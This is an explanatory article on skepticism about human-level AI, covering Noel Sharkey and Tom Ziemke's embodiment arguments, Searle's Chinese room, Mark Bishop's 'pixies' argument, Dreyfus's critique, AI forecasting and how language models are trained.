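# Skepticism about human-level AI within decades: Noel Sharkey and other experts

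## What the skeptics deny, and what the terms mean

Skepticism about human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that machines will not match people's general mental abilities, either within the next several decades, by present methods, or at all. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, is one of its best-known advocates, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden ruled the prospect out in the University of Sussex's *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human*. Leaders of the largest AI companies disagree. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that people may come to date the arrival of human-level AI to his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says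 human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The goal of human-level AI has guided trillions of dollars of investment and raised fears that machines will displace people, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). Governments have to decide how early to prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) warns that much of that preparation may come too late if the most optimistic company leaders are right.

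### Human-level AI and AGI

Human-level AI means AI that matches people across the range of mental tasks. The industry usually calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Neither term specifies which people or which tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ enormously in education, culture and the tools they can use, and that even a typical person is good mainly at the tasks their environment has prepared them for. On this argument, "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition of general intelligence. The objection matters less for practical uses of the phrase, since anyone can still compare a machine with a specified group of workers on specified tasks.

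Writers define human-level AI very differently. In its founding charter, OpenAI describes systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a psychological model of human cognition to divide general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and score a system across them. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a conspicuous weakness. Other forecasters go further and require a machine that equals the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

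The terms are confusing partly because "general" refers to the breadth of a system's abilities, while "human-level" refers to how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Musser notes that the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig could therefore announce in 2023, based on breadth alone, that AGI was already here.

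*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) traces the confusion back at least two decades, to a survey that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When researchers said in 2023 that they had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, critics largely agreed with them about what the model did but disputed whether that counted as a sign of AGI. Commercial interest makes agreement harder. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and that a company's definition tends to match the features of its own product. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor Brockman named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists.

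### Playing chess and having a mind

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible sequences of moves. From the current position, the program followed the possible moves, the replies to each, and so on to about twelve levels, examining some 200 million positions a second. A scoring function then gave each final position a number, low if the machine had lost its queen and high if it had taken its opponent's. The program used those numbers to score the earlier positions and played the move that led to the highest score.

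The philosopher John Searle accepted that the chess computer Deep Blue won, but denied that it understood chess or anything else. He made the argument in The New York Review of Books in 1999, in a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Searle asked readers to imagine a man who has never heard of chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols that mean nothing to him, and he uses the book to work out which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the symbols stand for chess positions and moves, and if the book is good enough he wins. The man still knows nothing about chess, and Searle held that a computer running the same rules is in no better position. Kurzweil objected in a letter to the Review that he had discussed Deep Blue to compare human and machine approaches to chess, not to prove superior intelligence.

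The chess room adapts an argument from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He gave the name "strong AI" to the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. Popular writing sometimes uses the term for AGI, which is a different idea. Searle did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. To argue against strong AI, he imagined himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching one set of symbols to another. His answers to questions in Chinese become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese.

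Critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, does understand. Searle answered by having the man memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The man then contains the entire system, Searle argued, but understands no more than before. This assumes that the man would understand whatever a system inside him understood, which defenders of the reply deny. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, attributed the deadlock to a clash between the intuitions of traditional philosophy and those of the newer sciences of mind.

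Searle was willing to assume that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, and his argument gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at any task. He thought an artificial device might be conscious if it duplicated the brain's causal powers, but argued that running a program is not enough to duplicate them.

Much of the skeptical literature challenges a broader claim, the computational theory of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, the classical version holds that the mind is literally a computing system, and that the same computation could in principle run on silicon chips, neurons, or pulleys and levers. If that is right, a suitable machine could carry out human thought, though the theory doesn't predict when one could be built or what it would cost. Sharkey objects to people's confidence in the theory. In a 2009 interview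 quoted in the blog post *Noel Sharkey on AI* (2009), he called it "merely an assumption, not a truth".

Doubt about the theory does not settle the practical question, however. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by a method that no human player uses, and a machine might match people at other tasks without copying how they think. Philosophers who hold that computers can only mimic thought often say that a simulated storm does not rain. This is a stronger objection to claims about minds than to claims about performance, because a correct proof printed by a computer is still a proof. Accepting the theory does not require optimism, either. Boden spent her career studying the mind's computational processes and still thought human-level AI was a fantasy.

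### Never, not by this route, not within decades

Skeptics make three claims of varying strength. Some say that machines will never have what people have. Others say that the methods companies now use will not reach human-level AI, though different ones might. Others say only that it is decades away. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, by Afifi-Sabet, reports an example of the second claim. Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of machine learning ability, said on a podcast that language models were a dead end for AGI and that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years, which implies that he thinks AGI is reachable.

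Any of these claims can be true while the other two are false:

- A language model matches people at every mental task in 2035, and Searle is right that it understands nothing. "Never a mind" is true, yet the present route led to human-level performance within a decade.
- Language models stall, and in 2035 a machine of quite different design matches people and has a mind as well. Only "not by this route" is true.
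- Language models do get there, mind included, but chips and electricity stay so scarce that it takes until 2090. Only "not within decades" is true.

"Never" also has a second, stronger meaning, which is that no machine can ever match human performance. If that is true, then language models cannot match it and nothing will by 2050, so this version implies the other two claims. An argument about understanding alone does not establish it. The relevant evidence also differs for each claim. A high test score counts against a prediction that language models would fail the test, but it does not affect Searle's argument. Showing that the mind is not a computation would not establish what machines will be doing in 2040.

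### What a forecast has to contain

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance that a defined event will happen by a stated date. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites an example from surveys of AI researchers, which gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That leaves a 40% chance that it will happen between those dates and a 50% chance that it will happen later or never. A newspaper could accurately report either that experts give human-level AI an even chance within about twenty years or that they think it as likely as not to take longer.

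"Unlikely within decades" lacks this precision. One skeptic may use it to mean a 40% chance by 2046 of a system that can do most office work. Another may mean a 1% chance by 2100 of a machine that can do everything a person can, including housework. The first has good reason to prepare for human-level AI, while the second has very little.

Changing the definition alone can move a forecast by decades. The researchers in that survey gave even odds of full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years after their date for machines that can do every task. Sarma and colleagues, in a review largely drafted by language models and checked by people, also separate the first existence of a capability from its wide use and from its effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. They also find that people with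 similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data, so definitions do not explain all of the disagreement.

A single outcome seldom refutes a probabilistic forecast, since things with a 10% chance do happen. A forecaster's calibration can be checked over many forecasts. Of all the events given a 10% chance, about one in ten should occur. A common penalty, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% gets a penalty of 0.81 and a forecast of 50% gets 0.25. No one has a record of this kind on the arrival of human-level AI, so a forecaster's skill has to be judged on other questions.

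### How companies train a large language model

Most arguments since about 2020 concern large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. A neural network is made of layers of simple, connected units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set those weights in stages.

During pre-training, the network processes an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet. Given the words "The glass fell off the table and", it assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the text continues with "broke" and the network gave that word 5%, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would give it a higher probability next time. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands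 of specialized chips. The network learns whatever it does of grammar and facts about glass because they improve its predictions, not because developers write them in. Predictions usually improve further when developers make the network larger and give it more data and computing power, a strategy they call scaling.

Post-training makes this general text predictor more useful. Developers first train it further on chosen examples, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, receives a reward or a penalty, and an algorithm changes the weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely. The reward may reflect the preferences of human judges or, in mathematics and programming, can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. The model can be rewarded for a right result even if no one ever wrote out the steps that led to it, so the claim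 that it "only imitates its training text" describes pre-training but leaves out reinforcement learning. Developers also train models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes more computing power during use and has brought large gains on hard problems.

The central question in many later disputes is whether all this can produce general intelligence. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word well requires considerable knowledge of the world, so mastering language opens the way to everything else. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, answers that a truly intelligent system would not have to train on the entire internet first. Hassabis, though optimistic, counts continuous learning among the unsolved problems, because a model's underlying knowledge does not automatically change in response to new information during use.

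As of December 2026, systems trained in these ways write software, operate ordinary computer programs and do original mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to AGI Society. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and said that a stronger internal model had generated the proof. Searle's 1980 paper and Sharkey's 2009 interview long predate these systems, so their claims about existing machines apply to the machines of their time.

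## Noel Sharkey: machines without living bodies

Sharkey trained as a psychologist and spent much of his career building the kind of system he is skeptical of. After posts at Yale and Stanford, in 1994 he became a professor at the University of Sheffield, where he worked on neural networks and on using them to control robots. British viewers know him better as the head judge of the television contest Robot Wars. Futurismic's *The dangerous dream of artificial intelligence* (2009) calls him a former "AI evangelist", and he says he was once a believer.

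In papers written around 2000 with Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Skövde in Sweden, Sharkey argued that a robot's behavior means nothing to the robot because it has no living body. In 2009 he added that nobody had shown the mind to be a computation. This objection would apply to any computer, however powerful, whereas the earlier argument concerned the robots of its day.

### Reflexes, tortoises and a tick

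In "Mechanistic versus phenomenal embodiment" (2001), Sharkey and Ziemke ask whether giving a computer a robot body could lead to strong AI, in Searle's sense of a machine that literally has a mind. Some researchers thought it might. Critics had complained since the 1970s that the symbols inside an AI program connect to the world only through the people who write and read them. A program may store the fact that a chair is something to sit on, but that fact is useless to a computer or a robot on wheels. The roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore built robots whose sensors drove their motors almost directly, with no stored picture of the world in between. In a companion article, *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (2001), Ziemke and Sharkey quote his claim that his robots "have bodies and experience the world directly".

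*Mechanistic and Phenomenal Embodiment* (Baxter, 2007) summarizes a paper in which Sharkey and Ziemke distinguished two extreme ideas of what having a body contributes. One, the mechanistic idea, is that cognition is simply the control system of a machine that senses and acts. This idea goes back to Charles Sherrington's research on reflexes and to the biologist Jacques Loeb, who held that light forces an animal to move much as it forces a plant to bend.

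Between 1948 and 1950 Grey Walter built two electronic "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, that worked on these principles. Each had a photoelectric cell to detect light and an electrical contact to detect touch, connected to small motors through a few valves and relays. Moderate light attracted the tortoises, while bright light, obstacles and steep slopes repelled them. When their batteries ran low, the bright light of their hutch began to attract them, so they went in and recharged. An observer could easily call such a machine hungry, though it had only two reflexes.

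The phenomenal idea comes from Jakob von Uexküll, a biologist of Loeb's generation who thought Loeb had left out the animal as a subject. Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it and acts in it. His famous example was the tick. She hangs motionless on a branch until she detects butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, and then lets go. If she lands on hair, she crawls about until she finds warm skin, and the warmth makes her bore in and drink. Uexküll accepted that each step was a reflex with a physical or chemical trigger, but he still thought of the tick as a subject with her own world, a very poor one in which only three of a mammal's hundreds of signals exist.

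Described this way, the tick looks a lot like the tortoise. Both run on a few reflexes and end up where they can refuel. Sharkey and Ziemke needed a reason to credit the tick, but not the tortoise, with a world, and they looked for it in how each body is formed and maintained.

### Grown bodies and assembled ones

Uexküll compared a watch with a newt to show that a machine follows its designer's plan, while an animal carries out its own plan and can often repair itself by the same means. A watchmaker makes the hands, springs and cogs first and then fits them together, whereas a newt starts as a single cell and its organs grow outward from it.

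The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela later made a similar distinction more precisely, apparently without knowing Uexküll's work. A thermostat keeps a temperature steady, whereas a living cell keeps its own organization steady. The cell's chemical processes produce its components, and those components keep the processes running, so the cell persists even as its molecules are replaced. Maturana and Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production. Cars and robots are allopoietic, meaning that something else produces their parts. Walter's tortoises, for example, could keep their batteries charged but could not make themselves a new motor.

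Ziemke and Sharkey used the distinction to decide what behavior means, and to whom. One of their examples is a robot that steers toward the calling song of a male cricket, as a female cricket does. Getting there can lead to mating and offspring for the cricket, but the robot has no needs that the behavior could meet, so only the researchers can say whether it has succeeded.

An obvious objection is that some robots learn, and Ziemke and Sharkey took it seriously because both worked on such machines. A robot with a neural network changes its responses with experience, and even its designers often can't interpret the signals inside it. In simulations, researchers had let a robot's body and controller evolve together. In one experiment, pairs of real robots made up words for the objects around them, and a common vocabulary spread through the group. Ziemke and Sharkey grant that these machines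 have some properties that Uexküll reserved for living things, including a history that shapes how they react.

It then argues that this is not enough, because people chose the task, started the learning and judged the outcome. The robots that invented words used them only for labeling. An embryo is a working organism from its first cell onward, whereas a learning robot remains a set of manufactured parts and a program.

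Sharkey and Ziemke limited their conclusion to the robots of the time. They ruled out what they called strong embodiment, a robot mind of the same kind as an animal's, for robotics "using current technologies", according to Baxter. They still saw a use for weak embodiment, in which scientists study a robot as if it were an animal to learn about real animals. The companion article ends by noting that researchers had begun to let robot bodies and control systems construct themselves together.

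One step in their reasoning is much broader than that conclusion and harder to defend. The companion article argues that nobody can put autonomy into a system from outside, because an organism's development only preserves the autonomy that its first cell already had. If that were right, no designed machine could be autonomous, whatever the technology. But life on Earth arose from chemicals that were not alive, so autonomy must have appeared at least once where there had been none. A chemist who recreated those conditions in a laboratory would have produced autonomy from outside.

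### The clever AutoHans error

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. His audience showed him a sum, and he tapped out the answer with his hoof, which impressed scientists as well as the public. Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was picking up small, unintended cues from the people watching, who reacted when he reached the right number. When the observers couldn't see the sum, he tapped an arbitrary number of times.

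Sharkey and Ziemke asked readers to picture a small robot called AutoHans that always drives forward, turns toward light and turns away from obstacles. Someone who doesn't know how it works might say that it likes light and doesn't want to hurt itself. The "clever AutoHans error" is to treat a meaning that the observer supplied as something the machine has. Believing that a robot tortoise is hungry because it seems hungry is the same error.

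Hans could not add, as hiding the sum showed, whereas AutoHans does find the light, just as well in an empty room, and the observer is wrong only about why. A modern AI system could resemble either one. If it solves examination problems by picking up hints in how the questions are worded, it will fail new questions that lack those hints, as Hans failed when the sum was hidden. If it solves the new questions too, it may still be like AutoHans and have no stake in getting them right. Failing the new questions would be evidence against human-level ability, but having no stake in them would not.

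The error shows that observers are unreliable judges, but unreliable judges are sometimes right, so it also gives no direct evidence that a machine lacks a mind. People who wrongly believed Hans could do arithmetic could still have been right that he was hungry. The claim that machines lack minds therefore has to rest on the argument from living bodies.

### AI as natural magic

In 2006 Sharkey and his wife, the Sheffield researcher Amanda Sharkey, applied the point about observers to AI as a whole. They called AI a science of illusion and placed it in the tradition of natural magic, the old craft of producing wonders by hidden but ordinary means. One of their examples was ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. It played a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed and turning their words into questions, and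 some of them confided in it. Another was Televox, a 1920s device that operated switches in response to tones sent down a telephone line. Its makers gave it a cut-out human figure, and newspapers reported it as a mechanical man. The Sharkeys also pointed to audiences at Robot Wars, who readily saw remote-controlled machines as fighting creatures.

Sharkey repeated the argument in a 2009 New Scientist interview. In a passage quoted by Futurismic, he said that robotics exploits "natural human zoomorphism", our readiness to see animals in things that are not alive. He put robots that move silicone faces to show empathy in the same tradition as the automata of Hero of Alexandria, nearly two thousand years earlier. He thought AI researchers might make faster progress if they admitted to being tricksters. He feared that people who believed the illusion would hand over war, policing and the care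 of vulnerable people to machines without compassion or understanding.

ELIZA is good evidence that fluent conversation proves little about the mind behind it, but weak evidence about systems whose work people can check. Anyone who asked ELIZA for a working computer program would have seen at once that it could not write one. When a system does write a program, whether the program passes its tests doesn't depend on what the user believes about the system.

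Persuasion is a harder case, because it depends on how people react. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (Moody, 2026) describes four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the human experts, even when the experts chose the issues, researched them in advance, practiced for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000. The systems also raised substantially more money for charity than well-paid professional canvassers. Sharkey could fairly call this natural magic, since any sense that somebody is there may come from the listener. But the donations were real, and if he is right that machines have no empathy, then empathy isn't necessary to out-persuade professionals.

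### "Merely an assumption"

New Scientist also asked Sharkey whether anyone was close to building a sentient machine. He said he saw no sign of even a first step toward one, and added that the computational theory of mind was only an assumption. As quoted in *Noel Sharkey on AI*, he said its believers tend to ask what else the mind could be, unless it is supernatural. He replied that a mind can be entirely physical and still be something a computer cannot recreate.

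He used the same point against the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected growing computer power to let machines surpass human beings, and against Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with machines. Sharkey dismissed both predictions as fairy tales that assumed intelligence was computational, saying "It might be, and equally it might not be."

His logic is sound as far as it goes, since a stomach is physical and digestion is not computation. But if the chances are equal, Moravec and Kurzweil have an even chance of being right on the point he criticized. Sharkey's remark is a reason to withhold belief in their forecasts, but "fairy tale" suggests a much stronger claim.

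The blogger who quoted him objected that the computational theory rests on evidence, like any good theory, and asked what Sharkey would put in its place. A reader replied that people can criticize a theory without having an alternative. That is fair in science, where "we don't know" is often the best answer, but it is less helpful to someone planning for 2040, who must still decide how much weight to give the possibility of human-level AI.

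### Weapons and the 2023 statement on extinction

By 2009 most of Sharkey's public warnings were about weapons. He told journalists that the armed forces had "a strange view of AI", according to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), and that robots lacked the discrimination to decide whom to kill. He later wanted governments to ban weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision. The Irish Times' *'Killer robots' are not science fiction* quotes him saying that he was talking about tanks, submarines, ships and planes, not the Terminator. This campaign fits his skepticism, because he fears a stupid machine that people trust as if it were clever. Engineers could overturn his claim about discrimination with better sensors and software, but not his argument from living bodies.

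In May 2023 a large group of AI experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sharkey rejected it in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, saying that AI posed many dangers but "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one". He blamed most of the risk on people who believed the hype, and he wanted regulators to deal with inaccurate and prejudiced systems already used in policing, courts, job interviews and airports. His response did not mention bodies or computation. He said the larger risks "don't yet exist or might never exist", which is a weaker claim than saying that they cannot exist.

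Other British professors who responded to the same statement saw the prospects differently. Martyn Thomas of Gresham College knew of no compelling reason why a computer could not do anything a human brain can. Tony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought AGI would probably come eventually but was not imminent. He expected it to need a mixture of systems, including some with a physical presence in the world, because language models could not reliably make complex plans. Cohn agreed with Sharkey that bodies may matter, but he treated a body as a component that engineers can add.

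Sharkey does not appear to have attached a date or a probability to human-level AI in any of this, and there is no known public statement by him about the models of 2024 to 2026. Nobody can therefore score him as a forecaster, and it would be a mistake to read the 2001 papers as a prediction about what machines could do by now.

### Different routes and different results

Sharkey often infers what a machine lacks from how it works. In the New Scientist interview, he compared playing chess against Deep Blue to arm-wrestling a mechanical digger. He explained that people need intelligence for chess because their memories are so limited, while the computer wins by brute force. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows that a machine can beat people without working as they do, and someone who only needs the task done has no reason to care about the difference.

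Whether a different process leads to a different result depends on what counts as the result. If it is a translated contract, it doesn't matter who or what translated it. But the process may be essential to producing a creature to which things matter, as blood matters to a tick. Sharkey and Ziemke were writing about this second kind of result. They asked whether robots could have minds of their own, and a machine that failed their test could still do every office job.

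Even as an argument about minds, the contrast between growing and assembling proves less than it seems to, because Maturana and Varela defined autopoiesis by what a system does now, not by its history. If an impossibly skilled chemist assembled a newt molecule by molecule, it would produce its own components like any other newt. The watch and the newt differ in both history and present organization, but only the organization matters to whether something is autopoietic.

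Decades earlier, Alan Turing thought that giving a machine a body was probably the "sure" way to produce one that thinks, as Brooks recounts, but he judged it too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what a more or less bodiless "brain" could do, and listed five suitable fields: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Bodiless programs are now strong in all five. Others have argued that a body matters for performance too, because so much human skill comes from having one. Test results bear much more directly on that argument than on Sharkey and Ziemke's.

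The philosopher Aaron Sloman thought that robotics had taken embodiment too far. *Some Requirements for Human-like Robots* (2009) accepts the tautology that a robot needs a body to perceive and act in the world, but objects to combining it with false premises, such as that intelligence requires a particular type of body or that all cognition is concerned with sensing and moving. Someone lying in the dark working out a proof is thinking hard but barely sensing or moving. This is a strong objection to the view that thinking is interaction with the world, but a weaker one to Sharkey and Ziemke's view, because they could reply that the person still has a living body.

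### A storm, an abacus and a cell

*Noel Sharkey on AI* accepted that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but pointed out that a simulated abacus really calculates. If someone uses it to add 17 and 25, it gives 42, just as a physical abacus would. A simulated chess player can likewise beat a human one. A simulation can fully reproduce what an abacus produces because that is information, not a physical substance like the water from a storm.

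This is a version of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role among a system's inputs, outputs and other states, regardless of the material. A functionalist expects the whole mind to be like the abacus. Sharkey's defender in the blog's comments replied that Sharkey had said "recreated", not "simulated", and that a computer can simulate gravity or a rainstorm but cannot recreate them. Different parts of mental life fit different comparisons. Legal advice and medical diagnoses are information, like the answer on the abacus. A simulated cell makes no molecules and nothing dies when the program stops, so thirst looks more like the rainstorm if, as Sharkey and Ziemke thought, meaning depends on a body that has to keep itself going.

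The same reader drew a more useful distinction between the claim that the mind is computational and the claim that it is computable. Astronomers can compute the orbit of Mars, though Mars computes nothing. If brains are like Mars in this respect, the computational theory of mind is false, but a sufficiently accurate simulation could still predict what a person would say next. That would be enough for human-level performance. To rule it out, a skeptic would have to show that the brain does something that affects behavior and that no computer could even approximate. Sharkey raised this possibility but gave no evidence for it. The blogger claimed that computers can simulate any physical system, but he admitted that the system's complexity and the available computing power limit the simulation's accuracy. Those limits could make human-level AI possible in principle but impractical for a very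 long time.

For claims about minds, the disagreement is about whether thinking depends on being alive. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) defend the view that it does, which they call enactive. They say that cognition depends "constitutively" on the living body. Flour is constitutive of bread in this sense, while the oven only helps to produce it. They treat the living body as an autonomous system, much as Sharkey and Ziemke did, and argue that the study of embodied cognition needs this idea to be a real alternative to functionalism. Without it, a functionalist can agree that bodies matter and still count the body as more hardware.

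Wheeler argues that Thompson's earlier version of this view connects autopoiesis, cognition and life in a way that rules out what may be the most plausible form of continuity between life and mind. The objection carries more weight because Wheeler is himself looking for such a continuity. Turner (2020) argues that thinking has its own conscious experience, which does not depend on the senses, and concludes that a conscious AI, if one is possible at all, would probably not need a body. This argument only removes the need for sensing, so someone who ties the mind to metabolism could agree that thinking does not depend on the senses and still insist that the thinker be alive.

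Ziemke kept working on the problem. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) treats the organization of living things as a subject for AI research and includes design principles. This suggests that Ziemke did not think the gap between organisms and machines was permanent.

### Mark Bishop and the humanity gap

Sharkey calls the computational theory unproven, but Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, tries to refute it. Bishop thinks there are strong grounds for believing that computers will never replicate all human mental faculties. He made this case in response to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned in a December 2014 television interview that AI could threaten humanity's future.

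Bishop's best-known argument starts by supposing that running a certain program is enough to produce an experience, such as the taste of coffee. When the program runs once with fixed inputs, the computer passes through a definite series of states, A, B, C and so on. A table can pair these states with the numbers on a digital clock, 1 with A, 2 with B, until every state has a number. Under this pairing, the clock goes through the program's whole series of states as it counts. If going through the states is enough for the experience, the clock tastes coffee. Under a different pairing it would have a toothache, and almost any object that changes over time could be paired with a program in the same way. Tiny conscious minds would then be everywhere, like pixies. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that running a program is not enough for experience.

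The usual reply, which the philosopher David Chalmers developed, is that the clock does not run the program. With different inputs, the computer would have done something else, but the clock would have gone on counting. Bishop answers that instructions the computer never reached cannot affect what it experiences during that run. Deleting them one at a time would change nothing that physically happens in the machine, so it would be strange if the experience faded away. Philosophers still disagree about whether unused possibilities can matter in this way, and the argument's success depends on the answer.

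Bishop uses the term "humanity gap" for the difference that would remain between a person and even an excellent machine. He infers that a person working with a powerful AI will always outperform the AI alone, and that machines therefore cannot leave people behind. But he agrees with Hawking that even machines that fall short of a human mind could be extremely dangerous.

Bishop's pixies argument is about experience, so it does not establish a gap in performance. A machine that experiences nothing may still produce better work than a person with an assistant. To show such a gap, Bishop also needs something like Roger Penrose's argument from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable, and Penrose argues that mathematicians can see some of these truths even when a given machine cannot prove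 them. Critics reply that this works only if mathematicians know that their own reasoning is consistent, which nobody has shown.

The persuasion experiments that Moody describes come close to testing Bishop's prediction. In a follow-up, the human experts used a coaching tool to practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. The AI still won. The experts trained with the tool but didn't have the AI as a partner, so a team that worked together throughout might have done better. Chess has a longer record of such teams. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the best programs are now so good that a human partner adds almost nothing.

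## Dreyfus, Prescott and Denning: the body, the evolved brain and unspoken knowledge

Sharkey and Ziemke asked whether a robot could have a mind without a living body. In the 1960s Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had asked the more practical question of which human skills programmers could reproduce on a digital computer. He thought they could reproduce few everyday skills, because people do not exercise those skills by following rules. Two recent arguments are similar. Tony Prescott and Stuart Wilson, of the University of Sheffield, trace human thinking to a brain that evolved to control a body. Peter Denning, an American computer scientist, argues that people cannot put much of what they know into words and so cannot put it into a machine.

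Dreyfus, Prescott and Denning each describe something that people have and machines lack, but it is not always an ability. Human-level AI matches what people can do, whereas human-like AI thinks the way people do. A perfect copy of a two-year-old's mind would be human-like without being human-level. Deep Blue was not human-like, yet it beat the world chess champion.

### Zeroing in and counting out

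Dreyfus's brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited Dreyfus through Stuart to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. The resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), compares AI researchers with alchemists who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

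Dreyfus found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had succeeded quickly at first and then stagnated. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, the chess program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. W. Ross Ashby, a leading authority on thinking machines, praised a geometry program for a proof that he thought mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the same proof to Pappus, around AD 300. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and mainly learned how complicated grammar and meaning are.

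Dreyfus looked for the cause in how people play chess. One player, thinking aloud for the researchers, noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and then worked through moves that might win it, which he called "counting out". Programs could count out, but Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, too few to have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders.

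Simon supposed that such players were counting out unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if the unconscious search was so fast and accurate, the player would switch to a slow, conscious one halfway through instead of letting it run until the best move came to mind. Dreyfus thought that the whole board influenced where the player looked, without the player examining it piece by piece. He called this fringe consciousness, borrowing from the psychologist William James. A simple example is a ticking clock that people notice only when it stops.

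Dreyfus thought programs also lacked the human abilities to see what is essential to a problem and to tolerate ambiguity, making a word or a goal only as precise as the occasion requires. In his example of betting on a horse race, the horse's age, jockey and past performance usually matter most, but an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner might decide the race. A program could never finish checking every such fact, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

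From this he predicted that programmers could handle memory games, simple logic and checkers, and could make a little progress on chess and go. He called riddles, natural language and the recognition of varied patterns "totally intractable" for digital computers, and concluded that "the boundary is near".

### The assumptions behind the optimism

In 1965 Dreyfus blamed researchers' confidence on a single assumption, that all thinking breaks down into simple, definite steps. In his 1972 book, which Dreyfus later reissued as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he attributed four assumptions to them:

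- The brain processes information with something like on/off switches (the biological assumption).
- The mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information (the psychological assumption).
- People can express all knowledge formally, so a machine could use it even if minds work differently (the epistemological assumption).
- The world consists of separate facts that separate symbols can represent (the ontological assumption).

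Dreyfus argued that AI needed at least one of these assumptions to be true, and that researchers treated them as axioms when they were only hypotheses. His case against the biological assumption was sound, because neurons respond in graded as well as all-or-nothing ways, but few researchers still held that assumption by the early 1970s.

The epistemological assumption is the most important one for today's AI. It conflates the idea that somebody could write down the rules for recognizing a face with the idea that some program could recognize faces, whether or not anybody can explain how. Dreyfus's examples from chess and language are strong evidence against the first idea, but they do not rule out the second.

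### How the 1965 predictions turned out

Dreyfus was right about AI built from hand-written rules. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in the 1970s, he recalled concluding in 1968 that the field was stagnating, because its successes were limited to very specific problems and did not generalize. The mathematician James Lighthill, who evaluated AI for a British research council, reached a similar conclusion.

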